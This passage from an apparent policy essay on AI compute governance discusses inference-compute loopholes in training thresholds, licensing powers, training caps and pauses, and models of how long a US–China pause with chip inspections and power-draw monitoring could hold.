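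A newer problem is that models can improve after training by using more compute to answer each question, either by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, in one that uses more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos list this among four ways to stay under a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding existing models.

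Ansari examined the thresholds in the EU's law and the revoked American order, and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a model to answer questions. California's law counts the compute used for fine-tuning but not for inference. He rated 20 ways to oversee models in use, from monitoring requests to blocking them, and found that companies already run the underlying technology for 15. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating to five, so the ratings are reasonable but not precise.

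The 15 mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found none adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. The duties would also fall on different people. Training has one developer, but a second company may adapt the model, a third run it and a fourth use it. If the AI company in the hospital example had adapted another developer's model to read scans, the Commission's guidelines would generally treat it as the developer of the result only when its changes used more than a third of the original training compute, though it might change the model's behaviour a great deal with far less.

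Privacy is also a bigger problem here than with training. A regulator can learn the size of a training run from a few billing records, but to learn what people ask a model it would have to see their requests, which for the hospital include patients' scans. Ansari concludes that training thresholds still help identify models that need attention, but that governments need other measures for what happens afterwards. That seems right, and those measures will probably depend mostly on the companies that run the models, because they can already see the requests.

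### Who could issue a licence

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission to run a very large cluster or start a very large training run. Singapore will soon license data centres of 10 megawatts or more, and BIS decides whether chips may go to Johor. Neither licence depends on whether a model trained there would be safe.

In the United States, no federal agency clearly has the power to require such a licence at home. The Defense Production Act let the Biden administration ask questions, a much weaker power than refusing permission. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. The export rule is narrower, but companies can still dispute whether it goes beyond what Congress allowed. WilmerHale sees the Treasury's part in writing the rule as a sign that agencies disagreed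 about whether to issue it.

This is a serious objection to an agency acting alone, but Congress could answer it by passing a law. It would be harder to decide what to test before granting a licence. A regulator can check a standby pump by switching it on, but developers and scientists don't agree on how to show, before training, that a model will be safe. Until they do, a licensing office could check security, staffing and plans for stopping the training run, but it would have to guess whether the model will be safe.

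Licensing would also concentrate power. Whoever issued the licences could favour friends or punish critics. The largest developers, which can afford the paperwork, might lobby for rules that keep out smaller rivals. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield acknowledge both risks and suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, letting companies appeal to courts, protecting whistleblowers and reviewing the thresholds regularly. They would also reserve controls imposed in advance for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.

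These safeguards would help against a careless or greedy regulator, but less against a government that ignored its courts. Private companies already have some of this power, with fewer safeguards. SpaceX, for example, could end its deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, without giving a safety reason or facing an appeal. A fair comparison would be between a licensing office and that arrangement, since few AI developers can freely choose their suppliers today.

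### Caps and pauses

A cap would limit how much compute anyone could use for one model, and a pause would stop the largest training runs for a time. The developer would carry the main duty. A cloud provider could enforce that duty by limiting the chips it supplied, but it would have to avoid cutting off customers that only run finished models, such as the stroke-scanning service.

Some existing powers come close to those proposed. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, but it can't stop a developer from training one on a cluster in Texas. Texas can cut off some large new data centres when electricity runs short, so officials there may be able to interrupt a training run to protect the grid, but no law lets them interrupt one on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

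Developers can pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, but outsiders have no general right to check that they have stopped. A government-ordered pause would also be expensive for developers, because their take-or-pay commitments would continue. A developer told to stop training models on 10,000 chips would still pay about $1.87 million a day for idle chips, at the price used earlier, unless it could switch them to serving customers.

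Some proposals would instead control how developers divide their compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares for customers and for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that spends 50% of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on making them safer and 45% on customers. A regulator could check the customers' share fairly well. Cloud providers can often tell training from inference, and one leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than paying customers. The safety share is much harder to check. A safety experiment can look like any other experiment and can also make the model more capable, so a developer could cheat by relabelling its work.

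Another proposal is to build a limit into the hardware. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield describe chips that could exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others, so that nobody could join tens of thousands of them for one training run. Nobody makes such a chip yet. A more speculative version would let several parties vote on whether a large run could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

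### How long a pause between rivals could last

The AI Futures Project proposes an agreement under which the United States and China would pause together from 2035 to 2040. This is meant to answer the main objection to a national pause, that a rival country would carry on. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters.

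*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement could hold if one country is six months ahead. In the model, if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries as the gap closes. So if both pause and the follower secretly restarts, the leader has 12 months to notice and respond.

But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model compute doubles every six months, so a secret restart goes faster the later it begins. After a year in which both countries comply, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

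Inspections have to deter countries from cheating on the pause. Gan values the outcomes at 2.5 for each country if both keep the pause, 3.2 for one that cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 for each if the pause collapses into a race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time, so cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

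If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month, their chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, mw must be about 0.383, so inspectors with 12 months need about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months. With less time, they need a higher rate, which costs more. In the model, each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and inspections cost each country 27 times m, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. At that rate the inspectors need at least 6.9 months, and the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

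The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month the agreement could hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

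Gan chose these values as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is enough to win, although in the same example the original leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. The 32% threshold is low because, although it makes cheating unattractive on average, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

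The point about compute growth holds despite most of these doubts, and it affects who would carry the duties. Most proposals for a pause put the burden on AI developers. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because the rest of the supply chain keeps working, with foundries making more chips and companies such as Crusoe filling more halls with them. If installed compute also stopped growing, the follower would need more than 12 months to catch up, and that time would no longer shrink as the pause went on. But Nvidia, TSMC, the data centre builders and the lenders who had counted on the rent would then have to stop too.

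Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Electricity readings are attractive because an inspector can take them without touching the computers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to test how much hidden work such readings could rule out. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machines' declared capacity, which is effectively no limit. Even a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41% of that capacity.

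For a cluster able to do 10^26 operations during the pause, 41% would be 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the EU's threshold. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the figure to 5.9%, or 5.9 × 10^24 operations, under their strictest conditions. One of the added conditions lets the inspectors rerun the declared work and compare the readings. A developer would then have to give its code and data to a rival government's inspectors, or find a neutral party that both governments trusted to do the rerun.
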